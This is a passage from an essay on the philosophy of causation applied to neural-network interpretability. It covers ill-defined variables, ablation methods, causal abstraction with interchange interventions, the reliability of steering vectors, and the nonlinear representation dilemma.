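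In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), the same researchers constructed the effect as well as the cause. They simulated 100 neurons that responded to images. A horizontal bar triggered a pulse of joint activity with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar triggered a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. From 10,000 images and the recordings that followed them, the algorithm grouped the images by their effects and the recordings by their causes, and recovered the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response. Half of the neurons sometimes produced a strong rhythm for unrelated reasons, but this did not affect the grouping. Grouping the recordings by similarity alone would have split each true class in two.

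The simulation contains an ambiguous manipulation too. Suppose an experimenter shows an image with a vertical bar and watches for the pulse. The probability of a pulse is 0.8 if the image also has a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't, so "contains a vertical bar" has no determinate effect on the pulse. "Contains a horizontal bar" has a determinate effect because the probability is 0.8 with or without a vertical bar. Almost all possible systems lack simple variables like this one, which cover only part of what the full set of classes describes. When researchers find such variables, Chalupka and colleagues take this as a strong sign of separate physical mechanisms.

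The method doesn't guarantee a small number of classes. In the worst case, every low-level state has its own effect and forms its own class. The method also needs low-level data that are detailed enough to begin with. If a hospital's records contain total cholesterol but not HDL and LDL, grouping the records can't separate the two, because grouping only merges states.

### Detecting an ill-defined variable

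In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Casini, Moneta and Capasso consider what researchers can do with records like these. They first show that standard methods of causal search go wrong. These methods infer causal arrows by checking which variables are independent of one another, both overall and among cases that share the same value of a third variable.

Disease 1 and Disease 2 are independent in the whole population, because HDL and LDL are. But among people with medium cholesterol, the diseases are related. Someone in this group without Disease 2 is less likely to have high LDL and so more likely to have high HDL, which causes Disease 1. With Spirtes and Scheines's numbers, 60 percent of those without Disease 2 have Disease 1, compared with 29 percent of those with Disease 2. A standard algorithm would infer from this pattern that both diseases cause total cholesterol,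 and therefore that changing someone's cholesterol affects neither disease. In fact, changing it could change the risk of both.

The same pattern appears when two variables really affect a third. If dairy products raise LDL and olive oil raises HDL, then both affect total cholesterol, and an algorithm that infers both effects is right. Tests of independence cannot distinguish the two situations.

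Casini and colleagues therefore also use the random variation in each variable. In their framework, every ordinary variable receives its own independent shocks and passes them on to its effects. A shock to HDL, for example, also reaches Disease 1, heart disease and total cholesterol. Total cholesterol has no shocks of its own, because HDL and LDL determine it completely. If it were an ordinary effect of the two diseases, it would also vary for reasons unrelated to them. So when the data show the pattern of independence described above, and the middle variable shares all its variation with the other two, Casini and colleagues conclude that it is ill-defined and combines two components.

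Existing statistical techniques, such as independent component analysis, can recover the shocks if they aren't normally distributed. The test also needs a measured effect of each component. With data only on dairy consumption, total cholesterol and Disease 1, the method can show only that total cholesterol may be ill-defined. Measurement error could also hide the problem, because it would look like a shock to total cholesterol alone.

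Casini and colleagues hold that a variable is ill-defined only relative to a set of variables. Spirtes makes a similar point about manipulations in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*. An action manipulates only one variable if it leaves everything else in the chosen set unchanged. If the set consists of total cholesterol, LDL and heart disease, a drug that raises only HDL manipulates only total cholesterol. If the set also includes HDL, the same drug manipulates two variables, HDL and total cholesterol.

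### Differences in components and differences in context

Dong calls a variable without a definite effect "heterogeneous." A variable can be heterogeneous because it combines components with different effects, as total cholesterol does, or because its effect depends on the context.

The effect of biodiversity on an ecosystem's stability, for example, depends on context. Ecosystems with more species tend to be more stable, but two equally diverse habitats can differ in stability because their species interact differently. A conservation program that adds species may fail to make a habitat more stable if it ignores these interactions.

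Researchers can resolve the ambiguity in biodiversity and keep it as a cause if they compare only ecosystems whose species interact in similar ways, or if they hold the interactions fixed while they change the diversity. Neither approach works for total cholesterol, which Dong would replace with HDL and LDL.

The effect of almost every variable in biology, medicine or social science depends on context to some degree. For example, whether a drug relieves a headache depends on the patient. Excluding all such variables would leave few, so Dong asks only that the effect be reasonably uniform in normal conditions. Even differences between components can be tolerable, because coarse variables are easier to measure and apply to more cases. But an average can mislead, because a treatment that helps half the population and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero even though it affects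 everyone.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) cites conflicting studies of total cholesterol as a sign that total cholesterol is an invalid combination of HDL and LDL. That is plausible given what we know about HDL and LDL, but the conflict alone doesn't show it. Fat-handed treatments, which affect more than their target, could also produce conflicting results, as in the obesity dispute.

### Does interventionism allow too many variables?

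Conditional irrelevance excludes total cholesterol in the first version of the example, but it allows some very strange variables. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) objects that interventionism places almost no limits on what can be a cause, since any variable with at least two values qualifies. She directs the objection at Woodward's earlier claim that high-level explanations are sometimes better than detailed ones.

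Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red, and it pecks at a scarlet one. "Because the target was red" seems a better explanation than "because it was scarlet". Woodward's reason was that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that different values of the cause go with different values of the effect. A variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" fails this test, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target. But a variable with the values "scarlet" and "cyan" passes, since the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so proportionality gives no reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet".

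If Woodward added that a cause should cover all the conditions under which the pigeon would or would not peck, red would be a better cause than "scarlet or cyan", but a catch-all variable would be better still. The pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain. A variable with one value for "red target, food, tickling or brain stimulation" and another for "none of these" would therefore cover more conditions than red does, even though no scientist would use it to explain the pecking.

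Preferring causal relationships that hold under many background conditions doesn't help either. One can write the conditions into the variable, as in "a red target in good light, or food with enough air to carry the smell", until the relationship holds everywhere.

The catch-all variable also satisfies conditional irrelevance, because the pigeon pecks whichever of the four things happens. A variable therefore needs more than a determinate effect to be a good one. Franklin-Hall mentions two possible remedies. Philosophers could require causes to be natural properties in some metaphysical sense, but they would probably have to take the list of natural properties from science. Or they could adopt a practical limit, such as Campbell's proposal to prefer variables that people can already manipulate.

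Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that interventionists need no such addition to prefer red. On their view, an explanation identifies interventions that would have changed the outcome. Citing red gives all the information that citing "scarlet or cyan" gives, and more, because changing the target to cyan is one way to make it not red.

Citing the catch-all variable, by contrast, implies only that the pigeon would not have pecked if someone had made sure that there was no red target, no food, no tickling and no brain stimulation. Unlike citing red, it doesn't imply that changing the color alone would have stopped the pecking, because the pigeon might also have been getting food. Changing the color also isn't an intervention on the catch-all variable, because such an intervention would have to control the food and the tickling as well, and changing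 the color leaves them to their usual causes. An interventionist can therefore prefer red to scarlet without having to prefer the catch-all variable to red.

Blanchard's reply explains why citing red gives the better explanation, but it doesn't stop the catch-all variable from counting as a cause. Woodward has revised his account of proportionality in response to such criticisms. He claims only that when conditional irrelevance holds, we may use the higher-level variable without losing anything, though the explanation it gives need not be better than a lower-level one.

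He also concedes that a variable could meet his conditions and still be so scattered across lower-level facts that nobody could measure or manipulate it by high-level means. He would exclude such variables by requiring a kind of coherence, like that of a gas in a heat bath, whose molecules all respond in a coordinated way, but he says he doesn't know how to state this requirement precisely.

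## The many activation states that share one feature value

A feature's value is a single number calculated from the thousands of entries in an activation vector h. It is the dot product r·h, where r is the feature's read direction. Adding any vector perpendicular to r to the activation vector leaves the product unchanged, so many activation vectors share each value and form what is called a level set. Each level set is a line if activation vectors have two entries, and a hyperplane (a flat surface) with 4,095 dimensions if they have 4,096.

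In the two-feature example, harmfulness x has the read direction (1, −0.75), so x is 0 wherever the first entry of h is 0.75 times the second. Two of the edits in that example moved the same request, h = (1.6, 0.8), onto this line. Subtracting a gave (0.6, 0.8) and a refusal score of 3, while projecting out x's read direction gave (0.96, 1.28) and a score of 4.8. Both edits fit the description "set harmfulness to zero", so that description doesn't determine the score. Setting harmfulness to zero is an ambiguous manipulation in Spirtes and Scheines's sense, like setting total cholesterol to medium.

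A researcher who also has the read direction for rudeness, y, can describe the second edit as a fat-handed intervention on x, because it raised y from 1 to 1.6. Setting x to 0 and y to 1 together leaves only one possible activation vector, (0.6, 0.8). The second edit therefore counts as fat-handed if the list of variables includes rudeness, and as ambiguous if it doesn't. Nobody has the full list for a real model. Fixing the values of 50 features in a vector with 4,096 entries still leaves at least 4,046 dimensions open.

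All the ways of setting x give the same refusal score Y only if x alone determines Y. In terms of the two entries of h, Y = 2h₁ + 2.25h₂, or Y = g·h with g = (2, 2.25). Adding a vector d to h changes x by r·d and Y by g·d. So x alone determines Y only if every d that leaves x unchanged also leaves Y unchanged, which requires g to be a multiple of r. Here g is not a multiple of r, because rudeness affects refusal too. This is why steering along a and steering along x's read direction gave such different results.

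### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Researchers can remove the same part of a network in different ways. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) lists four common methods, which replace the part's activations with zeros, averages, random noise, or activations copied from a different input (called resampling). Removing parts of a network resembles lesion studies in neuroscience. According to Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, early researchers disabled units at random and found that performance usually declined gradually. Later researchers targeted particular units to find out what each contributed.

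A made-up example shows how much the method can matter. Suppose a model refuses whenever x is above 1, and x is 3 on half of all prompts and 0 on the rest. The table shows what happens on a prompt where x is 3.

| Edit | Value of x | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Yes |
| Zero ablation | 0 | No |
| Mean ablation | 1.5 | Yes |
| Resampled ablation | 0 or 3, equally often | Half the time |

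Someone who tried only mean ablation would conclude that x plays no part in refusal. No prompt here produces the mean value, even though the mean is supposed to be more typical than zero. Zero does occur naturally in this case, but if x ranged from 5 to 8, setting it to 0 would test the model far outside its normal range. Resampling uses only natural values, though it can put them in contexts where they never occur. Mean and resampled ablation would give the same result on average if the later layers were linear, but a threshold is not linear.

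These are three different settings of x, but researchers usually report each of them as removing the component. Geiger and colleagues represent an ablation study with a high-level model that has an input, an output and a yes-or-no variable Z for whether the component has been ablated. Z is "no" when the component has the activation that the input normally produces, and "yes" otherwise. All three ablations in the table set Z to "yes", unless the resampled value happens to equal the original one. In the example, knowing that Z is "yes" isn't enough to determine the effect on refusal. The high-level model also has no variable for the concept that the component is thought to represent, so Geiger and colleagues say that ablation studies are meant to establish whether a model uses a concept and don't describe how.

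Resampling can also test whether different activations that share one feature value have the same effect on the model. In causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, researchers start with a hypothesis about which high-level variable each part of the network represents. They replace each part's activation with one from another input that gives the variable the same value. If a component represents only how harmful a request is, an activation from an equally harmful request should work just as well, even if that request is longer or more polite. Connections outside the hypothesized circuit receive activations from randomly chosen inputs. The score is the proportion of the model's performance that remains after these replacements.

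Causal scrubbing comes close to directly testing Woodward's third condition for conditional irrelevance, that further lower-level changes make no difference once the upper-level value is fixed. It doesn't test his second condition, that changing the upper-level value changes the outcome. As Geiger and colleagues point out, causal scrubbing uses the high-level model only to choose inputs and never intervenes on that model.

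### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction covers both conditions. It compares a network with a high-level causal model, usually a simple algorithm for the same task. An alignment assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable of the algorithm, along with a function τ that converts the group's activations into a value of that variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input and every intervention that the alignment covers,

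τ(result of the intervention in the network) = result of the translated intervention in the algorithm

On the left, the researcher edits the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, they translate the edit and then make it in the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* makes the role of the alignment explicit.

The alignment specifies where in the network each variable is represented. That 2026 paper notes that agreement under matching interventions does not by itself show these locations.

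The equation also constrains level sets, each made up of the many activation states that τ translates into the same value of a variable. For a given input, the algorithm has only one answer for each value, so all the states in a level set must lead the network to the same answer. The output scores can differ, because τ also translates the output, and scores of 0.1 and 5 may both count as "true".

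Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives two inputs, p and q, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and decides whether both are true. It has two hidden neurons:

H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if H₁ + H₂ − 1.8 is positive, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. The proposed algorithm stores p in a variable V₁ and q in a variable V₂, then checks whether both are true. Suppose the alignment matches H₁ with V₁ and H₂ with V₂. One interchange intervention then goes as follows:

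1. Run the network on the base input, p = 0 and q = 1. H₁ is −0.34 and H₂ is 0.94.
2. Run it on the source input, p = 1 and q = 1. H₁ is 0.60.
3. Run the base input again with H₁ set to 0.60. The score is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers "false".
4. Make the same change in the algorithm, copying V₁ = true from the source. V₂ is already true, so the algorithm answers "true".

The answers differ, so the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under this alignment. But the test succeeds for the same base input with a different source, as the table shows.

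| What is copied | Source | Value copied | Score | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | p = 1, q = 0 | 0.94 | 0.08 | True | True |
| H₁ | p = 1, q = 1 | 0.60 | −0.26 | False | True |
| First rotated coordinate | p = 1, q = 0 | 1 | 0.08 | True | True |
| First rotated coordinate | p = 1, q = 1 | 1 | 0.08 | True | True |

Under the first alignment, H₁ = 0.94 and H₁ = 0.60 are two realizations of "V₁ is true" with different effects, so setting V₁ to true is ambiguous. The alignment causes this ambiguity. Rotating the vector (H₁, H₂) by −20 degrees gives two new coordinates exactly equal to p and q, and in these coordinates "V₁ is true" has only one realization.

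Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Four inputs make 16 pairs of base and source. Copying H₁ gives the right answer for 15 pairs (94 percent), and copying the rotated coordinate gives it for all 16. The 94 percent is less impressive given that a network that always answered "false" after the edit would score 75 percent.

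Researchers construct τ for the hidden neurons by running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs and labeling each activation state with the value that the algorithm's variable takes. Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* that this fails if two inputs produce the same activation state but different values of the variable. No consistent label then exists, and the algorithm is not an abstraction under that alignment.

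### Learning the subspace

In a network with thousands of neurons, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search learns it. Researchers choose an algorithm, one of its variables and a number of dimensions k, and start with an arbitrary rotation matrix R. They then repeat four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and multiply both activation vectors by R.
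2. Replace the first k entries of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
3. Undo the rotation and let the network finish its run.
4. Compare its answer with the algorithm's answer after the same swap, and adjust R slightly to reduce the error.

The network's own weights stay fixed during training. After training, the first k rotated coordinates define the subspace that the method matches with the variable. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) contrasts this method with interventions on neurons, which rest on the implicit assumption that each variable has its own set of neurons.

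Geiger and colleagues tested distributed alignment search on a small network trained on hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The search found subspaces for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with 100 percent interchange accuracy. In a second test, a language model classified whether one sentence implied another when the two differed by a single word. The search again reached 100 percent, for a variable recording whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, as "dog" entails "mammal".

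The entailment and equality subspaces both had perfect scores, but the researchers could split only the entailment subspace into one representation of each word. It therefore stored the words and not the relation between them. Every pair of words in which the first entails the second is a different realization of "true", and all of these realizations led to the right answer even though the network had not yet worked out the relation at that point. Realizations can therefore agree before the network itself has computed the variable, so their agreement is weaker evidence of that computation than it seems.

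### Steering as a setting

Steering often produces activations that no input produces, and these have no label under this construction. Geiger and colleagues explain how steering can still fit the framework. Causal abstraction uses a second map, from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, and researchers can define this map on steering edits. For example, they can stipulate that adding 8v at layer 15 counts as setting a variable called "refuse" to true. If the network then refuses whenever they add the vector, a simple model in which "refuse" causes refusal correctly describes the steered network.

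Geiger and colleagues add that an analysis of this kind may show how to control a network's reasoning without showing how the network reasons. Their extreme case is an activation that has the same value on every input, like the dormant coordinate q in the patching example. Steering it may change the output, but an interchange intervention on it never can. They also note that a successful interchange analysis does show how to control the network.

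The stipulation about 8v gives "refuse" no value in an unedited run. It leaves open whether the model represents anything like "refuse" when it refuses without being steered, and whether ordinary variation along v has any effect. Someone who monitors v to predict refusals is relying on unedited runs, which the steering experiment did not test.

### How steering effects vary across prompts

Adding 8v to ten prompts gives ten different activation vectors, all of which count as "refuse is true" under the stipulation. This setting has a determinate effect only if steering does the same thing on every prompt. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that it often doesn't. Vectors that worked on average had little effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Reliability also depended heavily on the behavior, and some could not be steered at all.

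In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why steering vectors can be unreliable. The study tested difference-of-means vectors in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Two properties of the training activations predicted how reliable a vector would be.

The first was how closely the differences pointed in the same direction as their average. If the differences for two pairs of examples are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), each has a cosine of 0.95 with their average. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cosine is only 0.71, and the average represents neither pair well. The second was how well the values along the steering direction separated examples with the behavior from examples without it.

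Braun also trained vectors with seven types of prompt. For the same behavior, the vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well overall, which makes it hard to single out any one of them as the direction for that behavior. Behaviors that were hard to steer with one type of prompt also tended to be hard to steer with the others. This suggests that the difficulty comes mostly from how the model represents the behavior rather than from the choice of prompt.

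Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents a behavior. The two correlations fit this explanation, but they would also appear if the model had no single representation of the behavior. The results come from one model, released in 2023.

The same edit to a feature can have different effects even when the feature's value leaves out nothing important. In the threshold example, adding 2 to x makes the model refuse if x starts at 0 but changes nothing if x starts at 3, and x fully determines refusal in both cases. To show that the value is ambiguous, a researcher would have to find prompts on which x is the same after the edit but the model behaves differently.

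### When the map can take any shape

When a feature is one coordinate of the rotated activations, the activations that share a feature value form a flat set. If researchers allow nonlinear maps, these sets can have any shape, and a map can group exactly those activations that happen to produce the right answers. The requirement that activations with the same feature value have the same effect on behavior then becomes too easy to meet.

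The network for "p and q" shows how. Consider a different algorithm for the same task, which first checks whether p and q are equal and then answers "true" if they are equal and p is true. Each of the four inputs has its own combination of the two variables:

| Input | Are p and q equal? | Is p true? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0, q = 0 | Yes | No | False |
| p = 0, q = 1 | No | No | False |
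| p = 1, q = 0 | No | Yes | False |
| p = 1, q = 1 | Yes | Yes | True |

A nonlinear map can work like a lookup table that links each input's hidden state to that input's row. Suppose the base is p = 1, q = 0 and a researcher copies "equal" from the source p = 0, q = 0. The combination "equal, and p is true" is now the last row, so the map returns the hidden state for p = 1, q = 1, and the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts. Every possible swap leads to one of the four rows, so the interchange accuracy is 100 percent, although neither hidden neuron computes equality. No rotation can achieve this, because the two inputs with p = q are opposite corners of a square, and no direction gives both of them one value and the other two corners another.

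Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version for interchange interventions. Any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under an unrestricted map, if four further conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
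- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in order.

The researchers argue that real language models come close to meeting these conditions, though they acknowledge exceptions.

Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not solve the task. They compared three kinds of map: single neurons, rotations, and reversible neural networks, which can bend the activation space. On hierarchical equality, a nonlinear map reached nearly perfect accuracy in every layer of a small trained network, while rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. The rotation result alone would normally suggest that the network had finished using the equality variables by the third layer. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex map exceeded 80 percent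 accuracy.

The second task was the name task from the GPT-2 experiments, and the algorithm's variable recorded the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size. The largest model began to improve at the task around training step 3,000, but a complex map scored nearly 100 percent at every step, including before training. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

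Even with nonlinear maps, accuracy stayed near 50 percent for one algorithm, which copies the first object in the hierarchical equality task and then computes the answer directly. Further experiments suggested that the map was too small, since the network appeared to retain the object's identity. A map may therefore be hard to learn even when it exists in theory.

### Restricting the maps

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks encode information. They advise researchers to use linear maps if they have reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. They compare this tradeoff to the older, unresolved debate about how complex a probe may be. Linear maps can also give misleading results, because rotations, which are linear, sometimes scored higher than the network's own task accuracy.

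Thomas Icard, who helped develop causal abstraction, defends the framework with several co-authors in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it. Such a map gives complete control in principle over everything the algorithm describes. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on untested inputs.

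Suppose a child can solve hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child does so by comparing the two relations, they should also succeed with arrows once they can tell up from down. An explanation that works only for the original pictures does not capture what the child learned. The lookup table for "p and q" has the same weakness, because it has no entries for activations outside its four rows. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear map also showed this weakness in practice, with low accuracy when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences.

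Generalization also gives a reason to prefer linear maps, if they are closer to how networks use information. Icard and his co-authors cite a 2025 experiment by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would perform on new versions of a task. They say nobody has yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite several papers as strong evidence that some concepts are nonlinear. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because both groups cite work on features that need more than one dimension, which Icard and his co-authors still count as linear.

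### Several explanations of one network

Even with simple networks and strict tests, more than one explanation may fit the data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to search for explanations in two ways.

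The first search tested every circuit, or part of the network connecting the inputs to the output, by running it with everything else removed. It found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. It then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neuron's activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

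In the second search, the researchers started with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 different mappings with 100 percent interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. So the test did not determine which algorithm the network used or where it carried out the steps.

The median number of explanations rose as the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations.

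XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so a test on it can rule out little. The effect of training on several gates fits this explanation, and richer tasks may narrow the choice further. But Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, but these alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They accept that language models might be different, but think anyone who believes this should show why.

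Preferring the simplest explanation did not single out one candidate in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They suggest stricter tests that account for every state of the network and causally justify leaving out any component. Another option is to require several kinds of evidence for the same explanation.

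Researchers could also accept more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Similarly, two mappings with perfect interchange accuracy are equally good for predicting or controlling a network on the inputs tested, because edits based on either one produce the expected answers. Both mappings can correctly describe what those edits do without supporting the claim that the network computes its answer by one algorithm and not the other.

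## Features that cannot be set independently of one another

A causal model treats each variable as able to change while the others stay the same. For some sets of variables, this is impossible even in principle. Woodward turns the assumption into a rule for choosing variables, which he calls independent fixability. The rule requires that interventions can set each variable to any value it could take by itself, whatever values other interventions give to the rest.

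A combination counts as possible here if logic, mathematics and the meanings of the words allow it, even if nothing could cause it. Woodward illustrates the rule with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. One variable records whether someone says hello, and another records whether they say it loudly. Nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello, so one of the four combinations is impossible, and neither variable can cause the other.

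A connection in meaning between two variables doesn't rule out one causing the other if they can still take any combination of values. Momentum is mass times the rate at which position changes, but physicists still treat a particle's position and momentum at a given moment as free to take any pair of values. Similarly, wanting to drink beer can cause drinking it, although philosophers once argued that it can't because the two are logically connected. People sometimes drink beer out of politeness without wanting it, and sometimes want a beer and don't drink one, so all four combinations of wanting and drinking are possible.

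### Why the model breaks down

Suppose that the risk of heart disease is R = 2L − H, where L and H are the amounts of LDL and HDL cholesterol, and that a researcher adds total cholesterol, T = L + H, as a third variable. To find out what T does by itself, they would have to change T while holding L and H fixed, which is arithmetically impossible. The equation doesn't help either, because for any number k

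R = (2 − k)L − (1 + k)H + kT

Total cholesterol has no effect of its own when k = 0, and LDL has none when k = 2. Both versions predict the same result for every possible experiment. The problem disappears if the researcher leaves out total cholesterol.

A feature depends on the activation vector that realizes it in the same way that T depends on its components. In the two-feature example, harmfulness is x = h₁ − 0.75h₂, so x cannot change while h stays fixed.

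### Why no ideal intervention on a whole exists

Philosophers of science have studied this problem for wholes and their parts. When someone touches a mimosa plant, cells at the base of its leaves release potassium, lose pressure and collapse, and the leaves fold. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether such a process is part of the mechanism behind a behavior. It is if intervening on the process changes the behavior and intervening on the behavior changes the process. Blocking the potassium channels seems to meet the first requirement, and touching the plant the second.

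Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that nothing can meet the second requirement if "intervening" has Woodward's original meaning:

1. Suppose that I is an intervention on the folding, carried out to see whether the potassium release changes. I must then cause the folding.
2. The folding supervenes on what the parts do, so it can't change unless at least one part changes.
3. Changing I therefore also changes some part, which makes I a cause of that change too.
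4. The folding doesn't cause the change in the part, and the change in the part doesn't cause the folding, because a whole and its parts are not cause and effect.
5. I therefore affects the folding and the part by separate routes, as a common cause of both.
6. An ideal intervention on the folding may affect the part only through the folding. So I is not an ideal intervention.

The argument applies to any whole and the parts it supervenes on. Combined with Craver's test, it implies that no mechanism has any components. The argument doesn't apply in the other direction, because a part can often change while the whole stays the same.

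The fourth step is the easiest to reject. Bert Leuridan argues that, on Woodward's theory, the relation between a whole and its parts is a kind of causation that runs both ways. The folding and the potassium release would then cause each other at the same moment. Most philosophers who work on mechanisms find this too unlike ordinary causation to accept.

### Exempting the realizer

In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) changed his conditions in response to a broader argument that higher-level properties cause nothing. According to this argument, the lower-level state is already enough to produce the outcome, so the higher-level property adds nothing. The interventionist version requires us to test the higher-level property while holding fixed the lower-level state that realizes it, which is impossible, so the property never passes the test.

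The amended conditions drop that requirement. They allow an intervention on X to affect Y by a route that bypasses X if the route goes through a variable related to X by supervenience. They also allow the intervention to be correlated with other causes of Y on such a route. Researchers testing whether X causes Y don't have to hold fixed the variables that X or Y supervenes on. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, explains that an intervention on a higher-level variable changes its realizer at the same time, and that the realizer is not a confounder.

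This seems right for features. If the activation vector ruled out a feature as a cause, then the electrical states of the computer's chips would rule out the activation vector too, and no interpretability experiment would find a cause. But the debate continues. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) develop what they consider the strongest interventionist version of the exclusion argument in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, and then propose a new way to overcome it.

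Baetu, in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, objects that exempting some variables from experimental control weakens causal tests. Experiments establish causes by ruling out rival explanations, and the exemption leaves some rivals untested. The objection has some force for activation edits. Every route from an edit to the output passes through the edited vector, which realizes all the features at that layer. A researcher who treats the whole vector as the exempt realizer of harmfulness would therefore accept any edit as a test of harmfulness, including one that also makes the request seem ruder. The exemption should cover only the change in the vector that the new value of harmfulness requires. Rudeness remains a possible confounder because it doesn't realize harmfulness.

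### Unavoidable fat-handedness as evidence

Baumgartner and Gebharter found another problem with the amended conditions. Touching the mimosa now counts as an intervention on the folding, and it changes the potassium release, so the folding causes the release. By the same reasoning, the release causes the folding. They avoid this result by also requiring that at least one possible intervention change the cause strictly before the effect changes. The folding and the release always overlap in time, so neither causes the other.

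The theory is then consistent, but mutual manipulability no longer shows what Craver wanted it to show. Every manipulation of the folding is a common cause of the folding and some change in the parts, which is enough to explain why they change together. A model in which the potassium release is part of the folding predicts the same correlations as one in which the two only share causes.

Their solution is to use the fat-handedness as evidence. Suppose that researchers keep finding new causes of the folding, such as heat, shaking or an electric shock, but each one also changes something in the cells. We would expect to find a cause of the folding alone eventually if the folding and the cell processes were separate effects of shared causes, but no such cause can exist if the processes make up the folding. Repeated failure to find one supports the second explanation, although the next experiment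 could always overturn it.

For linear features, this search is unnecessary. If features A and B have read directions r_A and r_B, an edit d changes A and leaves B unchanged when r_A·d ≠ 0 and r_B·d = 0. Such an edit exists unless r_A is a multiple of r_B. So if every edit researchers have tried changes both features, and r_A is not a multiple of r_B, some untried edit would change A without changing B. The relation between a feature and its activation vector doesn't need this kind of evidence either, because it follows from the definition x = r·h.

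### Intervening on the input instead of the whole

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply that experimenters never intervene on a whole in the way the argument supposes. A roundworm backs up when something touches its head. A researcher who taps the head and records from a sensory neuron has intervened on the input to the process, and the input is not made up of the neuron's activity. They replace Craver's test with three experiments:

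- Tap the head while suppressing the neuron, and check whether the worm still backs up normally.
- Stimulate the neuron directly, and check whether the worm backs up.
- Tap the head, and check whether the neuron fires as the worm backs up.

If all three give the expected results, the neuron's activity lies causally between the tap and the retreat, which they say makes it part of the mechanism. They also require the activity in the different experiments to be of the same kind and in overlapping ranges. If a tap produces bursts of firing and the researcher stimulates the neuron with a steady train of 80 pulses per second, the two results can't be combined. The steering experiments by Shih and colleagues would fail this requirement, because their vectors were far longer than the natural changes in the activation.

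Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, respond that this turns the relation between parts and wholes into ordinary causation, because all three experiments look for a link in a chain from input to output. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees but doesn't think this undermines mechanistic explanation, which she believes gets its power from good methods for studying complex causal structures.

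The experiments can also succeed when no influence passes through the supposed link. In a counterexample by Baumgartner and Casini, there are three possible background conditions. The input affects the link only under the third, and the link affects the output only under the first and second, so the input never affects the output through the link. If researchers suppress the link under the first condition, stimulate it under the second and record from it under the third, they still get every expected result, and the values match.

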